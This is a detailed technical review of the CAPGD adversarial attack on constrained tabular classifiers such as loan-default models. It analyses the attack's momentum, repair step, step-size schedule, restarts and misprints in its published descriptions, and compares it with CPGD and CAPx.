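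Suppose the first update moved the row to (0.5, 0), measured as changes from the original, and the gradient is now perpendicular to that move. The trial step leads to (0.5, 1.0), and projection brings it back to (0.22, 0.45). The mix gives (0.42, 0.34), which is 0.54 from the original, and the second projection brings it back to (0.39, 0.31). With the mix, the row turns 39 degrees around the original, compared with 63 degrees for the gradient step alone.

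### Momentum away from the boundary

Inside the region the projections do nothing, and if there is also nothing to repair, the update becomes simple enough to solve. Write $d^{(k)} = x^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}$ for the displacement and $g^{(k)}$ for the gradient scaled to length one. Then

$$d^{(k)} = 0.75\,\eta\,g^{(k)} + 0.25\,d^{(k-1)}$$

If the gradient always points the same way, the displacement settles where $d = 0.75\,\eta g + 0.25\,d$, which gives $d = \eta g$, the same full step as without momentum. Many optimisers add the whole gradient to a fraction of the previous move, so steps in a constant direction grow longer. CAPGD takes a weighted average of the gradient step and the previous move, which cannot exceed the step size unless the previous move already did.

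If the gradient flips at every iteration, the displacement flips too. Let its settled length be $c\,\eta$. The previous displacement now opposes the new step, so

$$c = 0.75 - 0.25\,c, \qquad c = \frac{0.75}{1.25} = 0.6$$

For other weights, the result is α/(2 − α). Starting with a full step, the displacements are 1, −0.5, 0.625 and −0.594 times the step size, so their magnitude is close to 0.6 times the step size by the third update. Older gradients also lose influence quickly. The current gradient has a weight of 0.75, the one before it 0.19 and the one before that 0.05.

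Flips are likely wherever a penalty has a kink. The penalty |a − b| for an equality has the same slope at any distance from the solution, and the slope changes sign when the row crosses the solution. An attack that follows only this penalty with a step of 0.1 would jump back and forth across the solution by 0.1. Momentum reduces the jumps to 0.06, but the row still misses the equality. Shorter steps bring the row closer but don't satisfy the equality, which must hold exactly.

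This calculation becomes relevant only after CAPGD has halved the step size, because the initial step of 2ε always ends on or outside the boundary. Even then, the first displacement after a halving may be longer than the new step size. If the previous displacement was a full old step and the gradient keeps its direction, the next displacement is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625 of the old step, rather than 0.5.

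The formula for momentum has a misprint in both preprints. In place of the previous displacement, $x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)}$, the 2023 preprint and the June 2024 preprint have $x^{(k)} - x^{(k+1)}$, which defines the new row in terms of itself. Away from the boundary, the misprinted equation does have a solution:

$$d = 0.75\,\eta g - 0.25\,d, \qquad d = 0.6\,\eta g$$

Read literally, the preprints describe a plain gradient step at 60% of its nominal length that doesn't use earlier steps. The published version corrects the index, and its pseudo-code has the corrected term. TabularBench lists no parameter for α, and the paper's ablation includes no variant without momentum.

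### The repair

The repair operator goes through the constraints one at a time. If a constraint is an equality with a single feature on its left, and the row violates it, the operator replaces that feature with the value of the right-hand side. For the instalment rule, it leaves the loan amount, the rate and the term alone and recalculates the instalment from them. (The pseudo-code assigns the "penalty" of the right-hand side, but an arithmetic expression has a value and no penalty, and the main text describes the operation in terms of the value.)

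The repair operator can leave a row invalid, since it does not change a row with more open accounts than total accounts. Simonetto and colleagues therefore overstate its effect in the June 2024 preprint, where they describe it as projecting the row back into the space of valid data. They are more careful in the published paper, where they write that the repair does not ensure the other relations between features.

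The order of the constraints can also matter, because the pseudo-code makes one pass and does not return to earlier constraints. Suppose a table also held the instalment as a share of the borrower's income. If the operator recalculated this share before the instalment, the share would be out of date at the end. Listing each equation after the ones it depends on would solve this, provided that no two equations depend on each other.

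The published paper describes the repair as preserving bounds, immutability and feature types, though the pseudo-code has no line for any of them. Some rows may be unable to satisfy every constraint. In LCLD, for example, the instalment formula can give a value above the upper bound for instalments, so the repair must break either the equation or the bound. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts can produce invalid rows when the radius is large.

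In the 2023 preprint, the repair also rounds whole-number features, always towards the original value. If an applicant had 8 open accounts, an altered value of 10.6 becomes 10, and 5.3 becomes 6. Because the rounded value lies between the altered value and the original, rounding cannot break a bound that both respect. Rounding also brings the row slightly closer to the original.

### A worked update

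With the interest rate and term fixed, the instalment is proportional to the loan amount. Suppose that, on the network's scale, any reduction in the amount requires an equal reduction in the instalment. The radius is 0.5, the step size is 0.25 after two halvings, and the classification loss rises only when the amount falls. The last two rows satisfy the rule.

| Stage | Reduction in amount | Reduction in instalment | Distance from the original |
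|---|---|---|---|
| Previous row | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Current row | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.283 |
| Trial step | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.492 |
| Mix with the previous displacement | 0.413 | 0.225 | 0.470 |
| Repair | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.583 |

Neither projection changes anything here, because the trial row and the mixed row are both inside the radius. The repair then changes the instalment by 0.1875, more than the gradient and momentum together did, and puts the row outside the radius.

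This jump becomes part of the displacement that the next update uses. The attack doesn't record which part came from the gradient, so it carries over a quarter of the whole displacement. The next mix therefore includes a further reduction of 0.053 in the instalment, of which 0.047 is due to the repair.

Carrying over the previous displacement helps here because both rows satisfy the same linear equation, so adding the displacement between them keeps it true. The momentum term lowers the amount and the instalment together, while the gradient term lowers only the amount. For a non-linear equation, the old displacement keeps the equation only approximately true, and the approximation gets worse the further the row has moved. The second update of a run has another problem. CAPGD's pseudo-code does not repair the row after the first update, so the displacement from the first row to the second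 includes the correction for both updates.

The gradient does not include the effect of the repair. At a row that satisfies the equation exactly, the penalty |a − b| is at its kink, where software normally takes the slope to be zero, so only the classification loss sets the direction of the step. Suppose this loss rises by 1 for each unit taken off the amount but falls by 1.5 for each unit taken off the instalment. The gradient then points towards a lower amount and a higher instalment. The repair discards the increase in the instalment and lowers it along with the amount, so the step changes the loss by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 per unit, although it was meant to raise it.

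An attack could avoid this by substituting the equation into the model before computing the gradient. It would then treat the amount as the free feature and compute the slope of −0.5 directly. CAPGD instead uses the loss recorded after each repair to determine whether the step was useful.

### Rows that end outside the radius

Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that the repair can move a row beyond the radius and add that each iteration corrects the distance. But the correction comes in the next update, which also ends with a repair. In the worked example, if the gradient keeps its direction, the second projection of the next update brings the row back to a distance of 0.5, and the repair then moves it out to 0.567. With this rule, a repaired row can be up to 0.707 from the original, or √2 times the radius.

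The attack computes the penalised loss after the repair, and this loss has no distance term. So if the loss keeps rising with distance, a row outside the radius can replace a row inside it as the best so far.

The final test, which is part of Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), does check the distance. CAA runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. It accepts a row only if the row satisfies all the constraints, the model misclassifies it and it lies within the radius. A repaired row at distance 0.567 fails even if the model misclassifies it. CAA then runs MOEVA on the same application, so the failure may only add running time. When CAPGD is used alone, the failure counts as a correct classification.

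Repairing before the second projection, as in the 2021 version of CPGD, would avoid the problem for some constraints. Under L2, projection moves a row along the straight line towards the original. If the original and the repaired row both satisfy a linear equation, every row on the line between them does too. In the worked example, projecting the repaired row leaves the amount and the instalment each 0.354 below their original values. The projected row satisfies the rule and is exactly 0.5 from the original.

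Projecting a repaired row back towards the original can break a non-linear equation. Suppose one feature must be the product of two others, the original row is (1, 1, 1) and the repaired row is (2, 2, 4). If projection moves the repaired row halfway back, it becomes (1.5, 1.5, 2.5), but 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. L∞ projection can break even linear equations, because it clips each feature separately. If the instalment had to change twice as much as the amount, changes of 0.3 in the amount and 0.6 in the instalment would become 0.3 and 0.5 at a radius of 0.5. Seven of LCLD's ten relations are non-linear, so for credit data neither order of projection and repair guarantees both a valid row and a permitted distance.

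Two TabularBench settings are relevant here. One repairs equalities at the end of the attack as well as at each iteration, and both repairs are on by default. A final repair would also fix the unrepaired first update if it turned out to be the best row. The other setting is a "margin for epsilon" with a default of 0.05. The documentation doesn't explain it further, but the attack may use it to search within a slightly smaller radius and leave room for the repair. If the margin is a proportion, the working radius would be 0.475 instead of 0.5. That could leave enough room for a small correction, but not for the one in the worked example, where the repair moved the row from 0.470 to 0.583 away from the original.

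## When CAPGD halves its step size

CAPGD uses Auto-PGD's checkpoint formula and both of its conditions for halving the step size, but Simonetto and colleagues ran it for only ten iterations, at a radius of 0.5. The step sizes below are calculated from the printed formulas and pseudo-code, so an actual run could differ if the released code departs from these.

### The schedule for ten iterations

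For a budget of ten iterations, the formula gives 2.2, 4.1, 5.7, 7, 8, 8.7, 9.3 and 9.9. After rounding up, the checkpoints are at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, since the last two values both round up to 10.

The pseudo-code in the June 2024 preprint makes ten updates, numbered 0 to 9. Each iteration updates the row and then checks whether that iteration is a checkpoint, so halving the step size at checkpoint 3 first shortens update 4.

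| Checkpoint | Updates that count towards the decision | Rises in loss needed to keep the step | First update that a halving affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1 and 2 | 3 of 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | 2 of 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 of 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 of 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 of 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 of 1 | none |
| 10 | 9 | 1 of 1 | none |

A halving at checkpoint 9 has no effect because update 9 is the last, and the loop ends before checkpoint 10. This leaves five checkpoints that can change the search. If CAPGD halves at all five, the step is 1.0 for updates 0 to 3 and 0.5 for updates 4 and 5. The last four updates use steps of 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125, the last of which is a sixteenth of the radius.

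CAPGD makes its first four updates with the full step of 2ε, regardless of their results. This uses 40% of its ten-update budget and leaves at most six updates for a finer search. In a run of 100 iterations, the full step is guaranteed for only 23% of the updates. The difference comes from rounding 2.2 up to 3 and from the one-update delay, neither of which matters much in a long run.

### One failed update is enough

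In a long run, Auto-PGD's 75% threshold allows some updates to fail to raise the loss. With ten iterations, CAPGD's periods last only three, two or one updates, so every update in a period must raise the loss to meet the threshold. Two successes out of three is only 67%, and one out of two is 50%. Any threshold ρ above two thirds would therefore give the same decisions.

Suppose each update has a 90% chance of raising the loss, independently of the others. The attack then keeps its full step size past the first checkpoint in 98% of 100-iteration runs, but in only 73% of ten-iteration runs. It keeps the full step size past all five checkpoints that matter in 43% of the ten-iteration runs. A ten-iteration attack that is making steady progress will therefore often halve its step size because of one bad update.

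The first period can include a failed update without CAPGD halving the step size only if the budget is at least 14 iterations, the point at which the period reaches four updates. The shortest periods need a budget of roughly 65 iterations to allow one failure.

An update that leaves the loss unchanged also counts as a failure, since the formula requires the loss to be strictly higher after the update. If projection and repair return the row to its previous values, the loss is unchanged and CAPGD halves the step at the next checkpoint.

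Once the checkpoints are only one iteration apart, the one-update delay also means that CAPGD can halve a new step size before considering how it performed. Suppose CAPGD halves the step after update 5, based on updates 3 and 4. Update 6 uses the new step, but CAPGD then decides whether to halve again based only on update 5, which used the old step. Auto-PGD has the same delay, but it affects only one of the six or more updates counted at each checkpoint.

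Condition 2, which halves the step size when there is no new highest loss, adds little in such a short run. If every update up to checkpoint 3 or 5 raised the loss, the latest value is also the highest, so Condition 2 cannot apply. It can make a difference only from checkpoint 6 on, after an earlier drop. Suppose the penalised loss falls from 0.9 to −3 at update 1, and CAPGD halves its step size at checkpoint 3. The loss then rises with every update but is still below 0.9 at checkpoint 6. Condition 1 would keep the step size, since update 5 raised the loss. Condition 2 halves it, because CAPGD kept the step size at checkpoint 5 and the loss has not exceeded 0.9. The row may have been moving back towards valid values, and it now moves in shorter steps.

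### Slips in the description of the rule

In the June 2024 preprint, the explanation of Condition 1 contradicts the formula. The inequality halves the step when the share of successful updates is below ρ, but Simonetto and colleagues introduce it by writing that the condition holds when the loss has risen for "at least a fraction of ρ steps". An attack built from that sentence would halve its step after three successful updates. The inequality is surely correct, because it matches Auto-PGD and the explanation just before it that CAPGD keeps the step size while the loss grows and halves it otherwise.

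The explanation of Condition 2 is also imprecise. It compares the loss at a checkpoint with the loss at the previous one, whereas the formula compares the highest losses found by each checkpoint. In the recovery above, the loss is higher at checkpoint 6 than at checkpoint 5, so CAPGD would keep its step size under the explanation but halve it under the formula. The preprint also defines the highest loss at the $j$-th checkpoint as the highest in the first $j+1$ iterations. Checkpoint 6 is the third, so under this definition CAPGD would consider only the first four iterations. Auto-PGD uses the highest loss over all iterations up to the checkpoint, and the preprint's definition should presumably do the same.

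### Rounding in the released code

With so few iterations, rounding period lengths up instead of down changes the whole schedule. The TabularBench contributor guide uses the library's CAPGD as its complete example of how to write a new attack and links to cpgd.py, but it gives no checkpoint schedule. Since the library models its attacks on torchattacks, the released CAPGD may well have inherited the practice of rounding down, but this is unconfirmed.

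With that rounding and a budget of ten, the first period is two iterations long and every later one lasts a single iteration. The torchattacks version of Auto-PGD also makes its decision before the next update, without the delay in the pseudo-code. If every checkpoint leads to a halving, the steps at a radius of 0.5 are:

| Update | Printed formula and pseudo-code | Rounding and timing as in torchattacks |
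|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.0313 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.0156 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.0078 |
| 9 | 0.0313 | 0.0039 |

When the loss keeps failing to rise on a row, the attack in the right-hand column starts to refine its position two updates earlier and ends with a step one eighth as long. Anyone reproducing CAPGD from the paper would need to know which version produced the published results.

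### CPGD's preset decay

Simonetto and colleagues give CPGD's schedule for the step size as

$$\eta^{(k)} = \varepsilon \times 10^{-\left(1+\left\lfloor k/\lfloor K/M \rfloor\right\rfloor\right)}, \qquad M = 7$$

where $K$ is the number of iterations and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The formula splits the run into roughly seven stages. The step is a tenth of the radius in the first stage and falls to a tenth of its previous size at the start of each new one.

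In the 2024 comparison, CPGD had ten iterations, like CAPGD. Ten divided by seven rounds down to 1, so every stage lasts one iteration. At a radius of 0.5, the first step is 0.05 and each later step is a tenth of the one before, so the last is 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If the gradient has length one, all ten steps together cover 0.056, or about 11% of the radius, and nearly all of that comes from the first step. The repair can move the row further, as it can in CAPGD. By the seventh update, the step is too short to change a feature with a value near 1 if the software stores it as a 32-bit number.

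CAPGD's shortest step under the printed formula is 0.03125, more than six times the length of CPGD's second step. The attacks therefore differ in how far they can move as well as in whether they adapt their step size. CAPGD can cross the permitted region several times, while CPGD can hardly leave the original row.

The schedule makes much more sense for a long run. Simonetto and colleagues introduced CPGD in 2021 and tested it with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 iterations. Their main result on the LCLD loan data matches the 1,000-iteration run. The distances in the table again assume a gradient of length one.

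| Iterations | Steps of a tenth of the radius | Length of all steps together, in radii | Success on LCLD in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | not tested |
| 70 | 10 | 1.11 | not tested |
| 500 | 71 | 7.9 | 8.88% |
| 1,000 | 142 | 15.8 | 9.85% |
| 2,000 | 285 | 31.7 | 10.75% |

CPGD thus needs about 70 iterations for its steps to add up to the full radius, even if they all point the same way. With 7 to 13 iterations, the steps add up to at most 11% of the radius, and with fewer than seven, the printed formula divides by zero. A larger iteration budget makes the stages longer but doesn't change the step sizes. With 1,000 iterations, the last 574 updates together cover less than 2% of the radius.

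How much the limit of ten iterations handicapped CPGD depends on how it uses the gradient. If it takes the sign steps of the 2021 formula, each step on LCLD can be 5.3 times its nominal size, and the ten steps together would cover up to 59% of the radius. On the botnet data, where 432 features can change, they would cover up to 2.3 times the radius. The 2021 formula also has a constant step size. Only the later paper attributes the decay to the original implementation, so neither paper alone fully describes the attack.

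Simonetto and colleagues write that they used the settings proposed for each existing attack in its own paper. However, they ran CPGD for only ten iterations, a fiftieth of the smallest budget in the 2021 tests. They allowed LowProFool, another gradient attack on tabular data, 20,000 iterations with a small fixed step. Equal budgets for CPGD and CAPGD are reasonable for testing which attack does more with ten gradients. They are less suitable for testing whether adapting the step helps, because a preset schedule with longer steps might also have beaten CPGD's decay.

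The 2021 results suggest that CPGD had problems besides how far it could move. With 500 iterations it could travel almost eight times the radius, but it succeeded on fewer than one in ten applications. Increasing the iterations to 2,000 raised the success rate by 1.87 percentage points. On the botnet data, CPGD found no valid adversarial row with any of the three budgets. A progress-based rule might have used those iterations better, but only if the quantity it tracks predicts success well.

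### What counts as progress under constraints

In attacks on images, a rise in the loss means that the model gives the correct class a lower probability. CAPGD counts rises in the penalised loss, which can also rise because the row is closer to satisfying its constraints. The following updates use numbers from the earlier loan example, where a penalty of 1 means one month or one account too many. With two classes, the predicted class changes when the classification loss passes 0.69.

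| What happens in one update | Classification loss | Penalties | Penalised loss | Counts as a rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The row comes closer to being valid and the prediction stays put | 0.22 → 0.22 | 7 → 4 | −6.78 → −3.78 | yes |
| The row comes closer to being valid, but the model returns to the correct class | 0.92 → 0.22 | 7 → 4 | −6.08 → −3.78 | yes |
| The model switches to the wrong class, and the row is now one month out | 0.22 → 0.92 | 0 → 1 | 0.22 → −0.08 | no |

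Reducing the penalties should count as progress, since an invalid row is useless even if the model misclassifies it. But the resulting step size suits the penalties and may be wrong for the classification loss. While a row is far from valid, its penalties can change by several months or accounts, which easily outweighs any realistic change in the classification loss, so the penalties largely determine whether CAPGD halves its step size. If the row stays valid, the penalties are zero and the halving rule works as it does on images.

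The starting point therefore also affects the step size. A run that starts from the original row has no penalties to reduce, so any early update that adds more constraint penalty than classification loss counts as a failure, and one failure leads to a halving at checkpoint 3. A run that starts from a random, invalid point can raise the penalised loss for several updates just by reducing its constraint violations, and it keeps its full step size during those updates. The two runs may follow different schedules on the same loan application.

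The repair also affects the count, because CAPGD measures the loss after repairing the row, except at update 0, which the pseudo-code leaves unrepaired. For example, a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332. If update 0 lowers the amount to $9,000 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the instalment should be $299, and the penalty is 33 when measured in dollars. To offset that penalty, the model's probability for the correct class would have to fall below one in a hundred trillion. Update 0 therefore counts as a failure, and CAPGD will halve its step at checkpoint 3 regardless of the results of updates 1 and 2. The repair at the end of update 1 corrects the instalment and removes the penalty. This raises the penalised loss by about 33, so update 1 counts as a success even if the model has become slightly more confident in the correct answer. If the attack instead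 measured the penalty on the network's rescaled features, the penalty for the same error might be only a few hundredths, and the classification loss could determine whether each of these two updates counts as a success.

Halving does not help when the repair turns a step that would have raised the loss into one that lowers it. When a smooth loss falls after a step along its gradient, the step was usually too long, and a short enough step in the same direction would have raised the loss. The halving rule relies on this, but here the problem is the direction after the repair. In the earlier example of a loan amount and its instalment, the step was meant to raise the classification loss, but after the repair the loss fell by 0.5 for each unit of movement. A step half as long would still lower the loss, by half as much. CAPGD would count another failure and halve again, so the row would keep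 making smaller moves in a direction that lowers the loss.

Whole-number features can cause a similar problem if the repair rounds them towards their original value, as in the 2023 preprint. Suppose a feature takes 21 possible values, so that one unit is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A move of 0.03125 away from the original value is less than one unit, so rounding cancels it. If the other features don't change either, the loss stays the same, which counts as a failure and leads to an even shorter step. Small steps, which are a safe way to refine a good candidate with images, may therefore do nothing for a table with many whole-number columns.

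The 2021 results suggest that validity and misclassification trade off within the penalised loss. On LCLD, Simonetto and colleagues found that CPGD produced valid rows within the radius for 61.68% of the applications and misled the model on 22.03%. If these outcomes were independent, both would occur for about 13.6% of the applications, but they did for only 9.85%, so a valid row was less likely than average to mislead the model. On the botnet data, plain PGD misled the model on every row, while CPGD did so on only 17.57%. The penalties prevented most of the misclassifications without making any row valid. These figures are for CPGD, but CAPGD uses the same kind of loss, and a better step size doesn't change that loss.

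### Adjusting the penalties instead of the step

An attack can also adapt the weight of each penalty. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, from October 2025, presents two versions of such an attack. CAPX looks for one change that works on many rows at once, and CAPx finds a separate change for each row, as CAPGD does. Both multiply the gradient by a fixed learning rate at every iteration, and neither has a rule for shortening the step.

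CAPx looks for the smallest change that misleads the model and satisfies the constraints. It treats misclassification as one more constraint, with its own weight. Let $v_j$ be the amount by which a row violates constraint $j$, with a negative value when there is room to spare. The constraint then adds

$$\lambda_j\,\zeta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_j\,\zeta_j^2, \qquad \zeta_j = \max\left(v_j,\ -\lambda_j/\rho_j\right)$$

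to the quantity that the attack minimises. The multiplier $\lambda_j$ starts close to zero and the penalty weight $\rho_j$ starts at 1. After each move of the row, the attack adds $\rho_j\zeta_j$ to the multiplier. At regular intervals CAPX also multiplies the penalty weight by a factor τ if the row still violates the constraint, up to a ceiling such as 10,000.

Suppose an applicant has 23 open accounts but only 20 in total, a violation of 3. In CAPGD, each excess account adds 1 to the penalty throughout the run. With the formula above, the slope of the penalty is $\lambda_j + \rho_j v_j$, which is about 3 at the start. Assume the violation stays at 3, τ is 2, and the attack adjusts the weight at every iteration. After one iteration, the multiplier is 3 and the weight is 2, so the slope is 9. After two, they are 9 and 4, and the slope is 21. A constraint that the row keeps violating therefore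 gradually outweighs everything else. If the row then satisfies it with two accounts to spare, the multiplier drops from 9 to 1, and the attack can focus more on misleading the model.

When the penalties are too weak or too strong compared with the classification loss, halving CAPGD's step only moves the row more slowly towards the same poor compromise. Changing the penalty weights can alter that compromise, but it requires more settings: the learning rate, τ, how often to raise the weights, their maximum and the margin for misclassification. The CAPGD paper describes the number of iterations as the attack's only free parameter.

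The two methods would be hard to combine because CAPGD chooses its step size by comparing the loss before and after an update, which makes sense only if the loss function stays the same. If the weights change, the penalised loss can fall even if the row stays the same. A combined attack would have to recompute the earlier losses with the current weights before counting how many updates raised the loss.

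The printed algorithm for CAPx also seems to have a misprint. It takes the larger of the ceiling and the increased weight, whereas CAPX takes the smaller. As printed, it would raise every penalty weight to the ceiling at the first adjustment, and the attack would lose the gradual increase that is the point of the method.

In tests with a maximum L2 distance of 0.4 and 300 iterations, CAPx succeeded on 45.2% of the LCLD rows, compared with 19.4% for MOEVA and none for plain PGD. When both attacks ran for 625 iterations and MOEVA kept ten times as many candidates, MOEVA succeeded on 69.4% and CAPx on 56.6%, but each MOEVA iteration then took about six times as long. On four other datasets, from network traffic and industrial sensors, CAPx was ahead at 300 iterations and within about two percentage points of MOEVA in the longer runs.

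*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* does not compare CAPx with CPGD or CAPGD. Its LCLD model is a convolutional network, unlike the models in the CAPGD experiments, and CAPx ran for at least 30 times as many iterations as CAPGD. The success rates therefore cannot show whether it is better to adapt the weights or the step size. A direct test would run CAPx and CAPGD on the same model with the same number of gradient computations, and include a version of CPGD whose steps are long enough to reach the edge of the permitted region.

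## Starting points, restarts and the best point found

In gradient attacks, "restart" can mean running the attack again from a random start, or returning to the best point found so far within a run, as Auto-PGD does whenever it halves its step size. At the end of a run, both Auto-PGD and CAPGD output the best point found, which may be from several updates earlier.

### The original row and a random point

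Simonetto and colleagues run CAPGD on each row from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the radius. If each run has its own ten iterations, as the pseudo-code implies, CAPGD computes up to twenty gradients per row. CPGD has a single start and computes ten, so both attacks had the same number of iterations per run, but CAPGD could use up to twice as many per row.

The original row satisfies every constraint, so a run that starts there has no penalty at first. Most of the penalties also have zero gradient there, so the first step follows almost only the classification loss. That step is twice as long as the radius, and the pseudo-code does not repair the result, so a single update can move the run from a valid row to an invalid one at the edge of the region. Simonetto and colleagues added the random start to reduce the risk that the attack immediately gets stuck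 in local optima surrounded only by invalid rows.

The original row can also be a poor start because the loss can be flat there. If the model is so confident that the gradient rounds to zero, the row stays where it is for all ten iterations, even with the gradient scaled to length one. A random point usually breaks some constraints, so the penalties at least give the attack a direction.

Constraints can also prevent an attack from making progress from the original row. Suppose an applicant has 20 open accounts and 20 accounts in total, and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total. Each further open account raises the classification loss by 0.05, while the total has no effect on it. One more open account would add 0.05 to the classification loss but 1 to the penalty, and raising the total first would not increase the classification loss. From a random starting point with 24 accounts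 in total, the attack could raise the number of open accounts to 24 without any penalty.

A random starting point is almost certainly invalid. If the attack draws LCLD's 28 changeable features uniformly from the region within the radius of 0.5, half of all draws are more than 0.488 from the original, and a typical feature changes by about 0.09. The loan term is scaled so that 36 months is 0 and 60 months is 1, so a change of 0.09 is about two months, which is enough to break the rule on loan terms.

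The repair can correct much of this. Simonetto's thesis lists nine relations for LCLD, one fewer than the paper counts, and six of them are equations for a single feature. A random point breaks practically all six, but the repair recalculates those features from the second update on. The other three relations are left to the gradient: the term must be 36 or 60 months, open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, and recorded bankruptcies cannot exceed public records.

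The random draw must also leave immutable features unchanged. CAPGD masks the gradient of these features to avoid changing them, which also prevents it from restoring any that the draw altered. A run that began with an altered immutable feature could therefore almost never reach a valid row. The paper describes sampling from the whole region and does not mention this restriction, so anyone reimplementing the attack from the paper would have to add it.

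The run from the original row involves no random choices, so repeating it would give the same result, and only more random starts can find anything new. TabularBench uses one random restart by default. Simonetto and colleagues pool five random seeds when they count the rows on which CAPGD succeeds, so those counts include six different starting points per row. Removing either the original-row start or the random start weakened the attack on every model where CAPGD had any success.

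### Combining the two runs

CAPGD's pseudo-code takes one starting point and returns one row, so it does not specify how to combine the two runs. CAA takes a single row from CAPGD for each application. The attack could keep the row with the higher penalised loss, or test both and keep one that succeeds. These choices can give different results, because an invalid row from one run may have a higher penalised loss than a successful row from the other.

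In their ablation, Simonetto and colleagues combine the successes of two variants and calculate the share that each variant found. When they compare full CAPGD with the version that starts only from the original row, CAPGD's share rounds to 100%. CAPGD therefore missed almost none of the successes that the other version found, as one would expect if it tests the results from both starts. This evidence is weak, though, because pooling five seeds would hide a success that CAPGD lost in only some of them.

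### The missing return to the best point

CAPGD's pseudo-code follows the one that Croce and Hein published for Auto-PGD almost line by line:

| Part of the algorithm | Auto-PGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|
| First update | Gradient step and projection | The same |
| Initial best point | The better of $x^{(0)}$ and $x^{(1)}$ | The same, by penalised loss |
| Later updates | Gradient step, momentum and projection | The same, followed by a repair |
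| New best point | Whenever the loss exceeds the highest so far | The same, by penalised loss |
| At a halving | $\eta \leftarrow \eta/2$ and $x^{(k+1)} \leftarrow x_{\max}$ | $\eta \leftarrow \eta/2$ |
| Output | $x_{\max}$ and its loss | $x_{\max}$ |

CAPGD's pseudo-code keeps a record of the best point but never goes back to search around it with smaller steps.

The missing return to the best point looks like more than a single dropped line. Croce and Hein give the return its own paragraph, while Simonetto and colleagues describe the step-size rule, the repair, the starting points and momentum without mentioning it. When they summarize the pseudo-code, they also mention only that the attack halves the step. Simonetto's thesis reprints the algorithm with a slightly different layout and the highest loss as a second output, still without the return. But the thesis also repeats the misprinted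 momentum formula from the preprints, so the reprint is not strong evidence that anyone checked the algorithm against the code.

The released code may be different. TabularBench's documentation for CAPGD lists a setting called `best_restart`, which is on by default, and explains it only as "whether to use the best restart". The setting may well control the return to the best point, which Croce and Hein describe under the heading "Restarts from the best point", or it could make the attack keep the better of its runs. The documentation refers to *Towards Adaptive Attacks on Constrained Tabular Machine Learning*, a paper on CAPGD presented at ICML. Its abstract describes the attack as iterative and parameter-free but doesn't mention a return.

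The released code follows the structure of the torchattacks version of Auto-PGD, which does return to the best point. The authors therefore seem more likely to have left the return out of the printed description than to have removed it from the code, but the documentation is not enough to settle this. The ablation is not enough either, because it removes the repair at each iteration, the original start, the random start and the adaptive step, but has no variant that differs only in the return.

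### Late steps with and without the return

Without the return to the best row found, CAPGD may spend its last steps refining a worse one. At a radius of 0.5, two points in the permitted region can be up to 1.0 apart. If CAPGD halves its step at every checkpoint, its last three steps add up to only 0.22. Suppose the best row came from update 1 and the current row after update 6 is 0.6 away from it. The remaining gradient steps can't cover that distance, although momentum and the repair may move the row a little further. CAPGD still outputs the best row, but its last steps haven't improved it.

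Returning to the best point also affects how often Auto-PGD halves the step size. Under the printed formulas, the return counts as an update that raised the loss, unless the run was already at its highest loss. In the one-update periods of a ten-iteration run, the return can be the only update counted, and the step size then stays the same at the next checkpoint.

The following table shows a hypothetical run in which CAPGD halves its step at checkpoint 3 and finds no new highest loss after that. In the column without the return, CAPGD also halves its step at every later checkpoint.

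| Update | Step without the return | Step with the return | Starting row with the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Current row |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Best row |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Current row |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Best row |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | Current row |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | Best row |
| 9 | 0.03125 | 0.125 | Current row |

When the attack returns to the best row found, it makes three attempts from that row, each with a step half as long as the one before. Its final step is four times as long as it would be without the return.

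Returning to the best point can be less useful under constraints than it is on images. In a run from the original row, the first long steps may break so many constraints that the original still has the highest penalised loss at checkpoint 3. The attack then returns to the original and computes the same gradient as at the start. The new step of 0.5 reaches the edge of the region, where projection put the first step of 1.0, so update 4 would repeat update 0 apart from momentum. Update 6 would go half as far and update 8 a quarter as far.

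A run that keeps returning to the original, valid row tries shorter and shorter moves away from it. This is a sensible way to look for a small change that satisfies the constraints, but it doesn't help if the constraints block every useful direction from that row. A run that doesn't return, or one that starts from a random point, could drift out of the blocked area.

### When the best point is a failed attack

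With two classes and no constraints, it is safe to output the point with the highest cross-entropy. The model misclassifies a point when its loss exceeds 0.69, so if any point in the run is misclassified, the one with the highest loss is too. Penalties remove this guarantee. Suppose a run on a loan application finds two rows within the radius:

| | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 41% | 20% |
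| Classification loss | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Penalised loss | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Valid | yes | no |
| Successful attack | yes | no |

The printed algorithm returns row B because row B has the higher penalised loss. The run then counts as a failure, even though the attack had found a valid adversarial row.

An invalid row with penalty $p$ outranks a valid one if the model's probability for the correct class is lower on the invalid row by a factor of more than $e^p$. This factor is 1.35 for a penalty of 0.3, 2.7 for a penalty of 1, and about 1,100 for a penalty of 7. Small violations are therefore the most likely to displace a successful row. If the attack measures the penalty in months, a loan term that is off by one month has a penalty of 1. If it scales the term so that 24 months equal 1, the same violation has a penalty of 0.042, and a 5% lower probability outweighs it.

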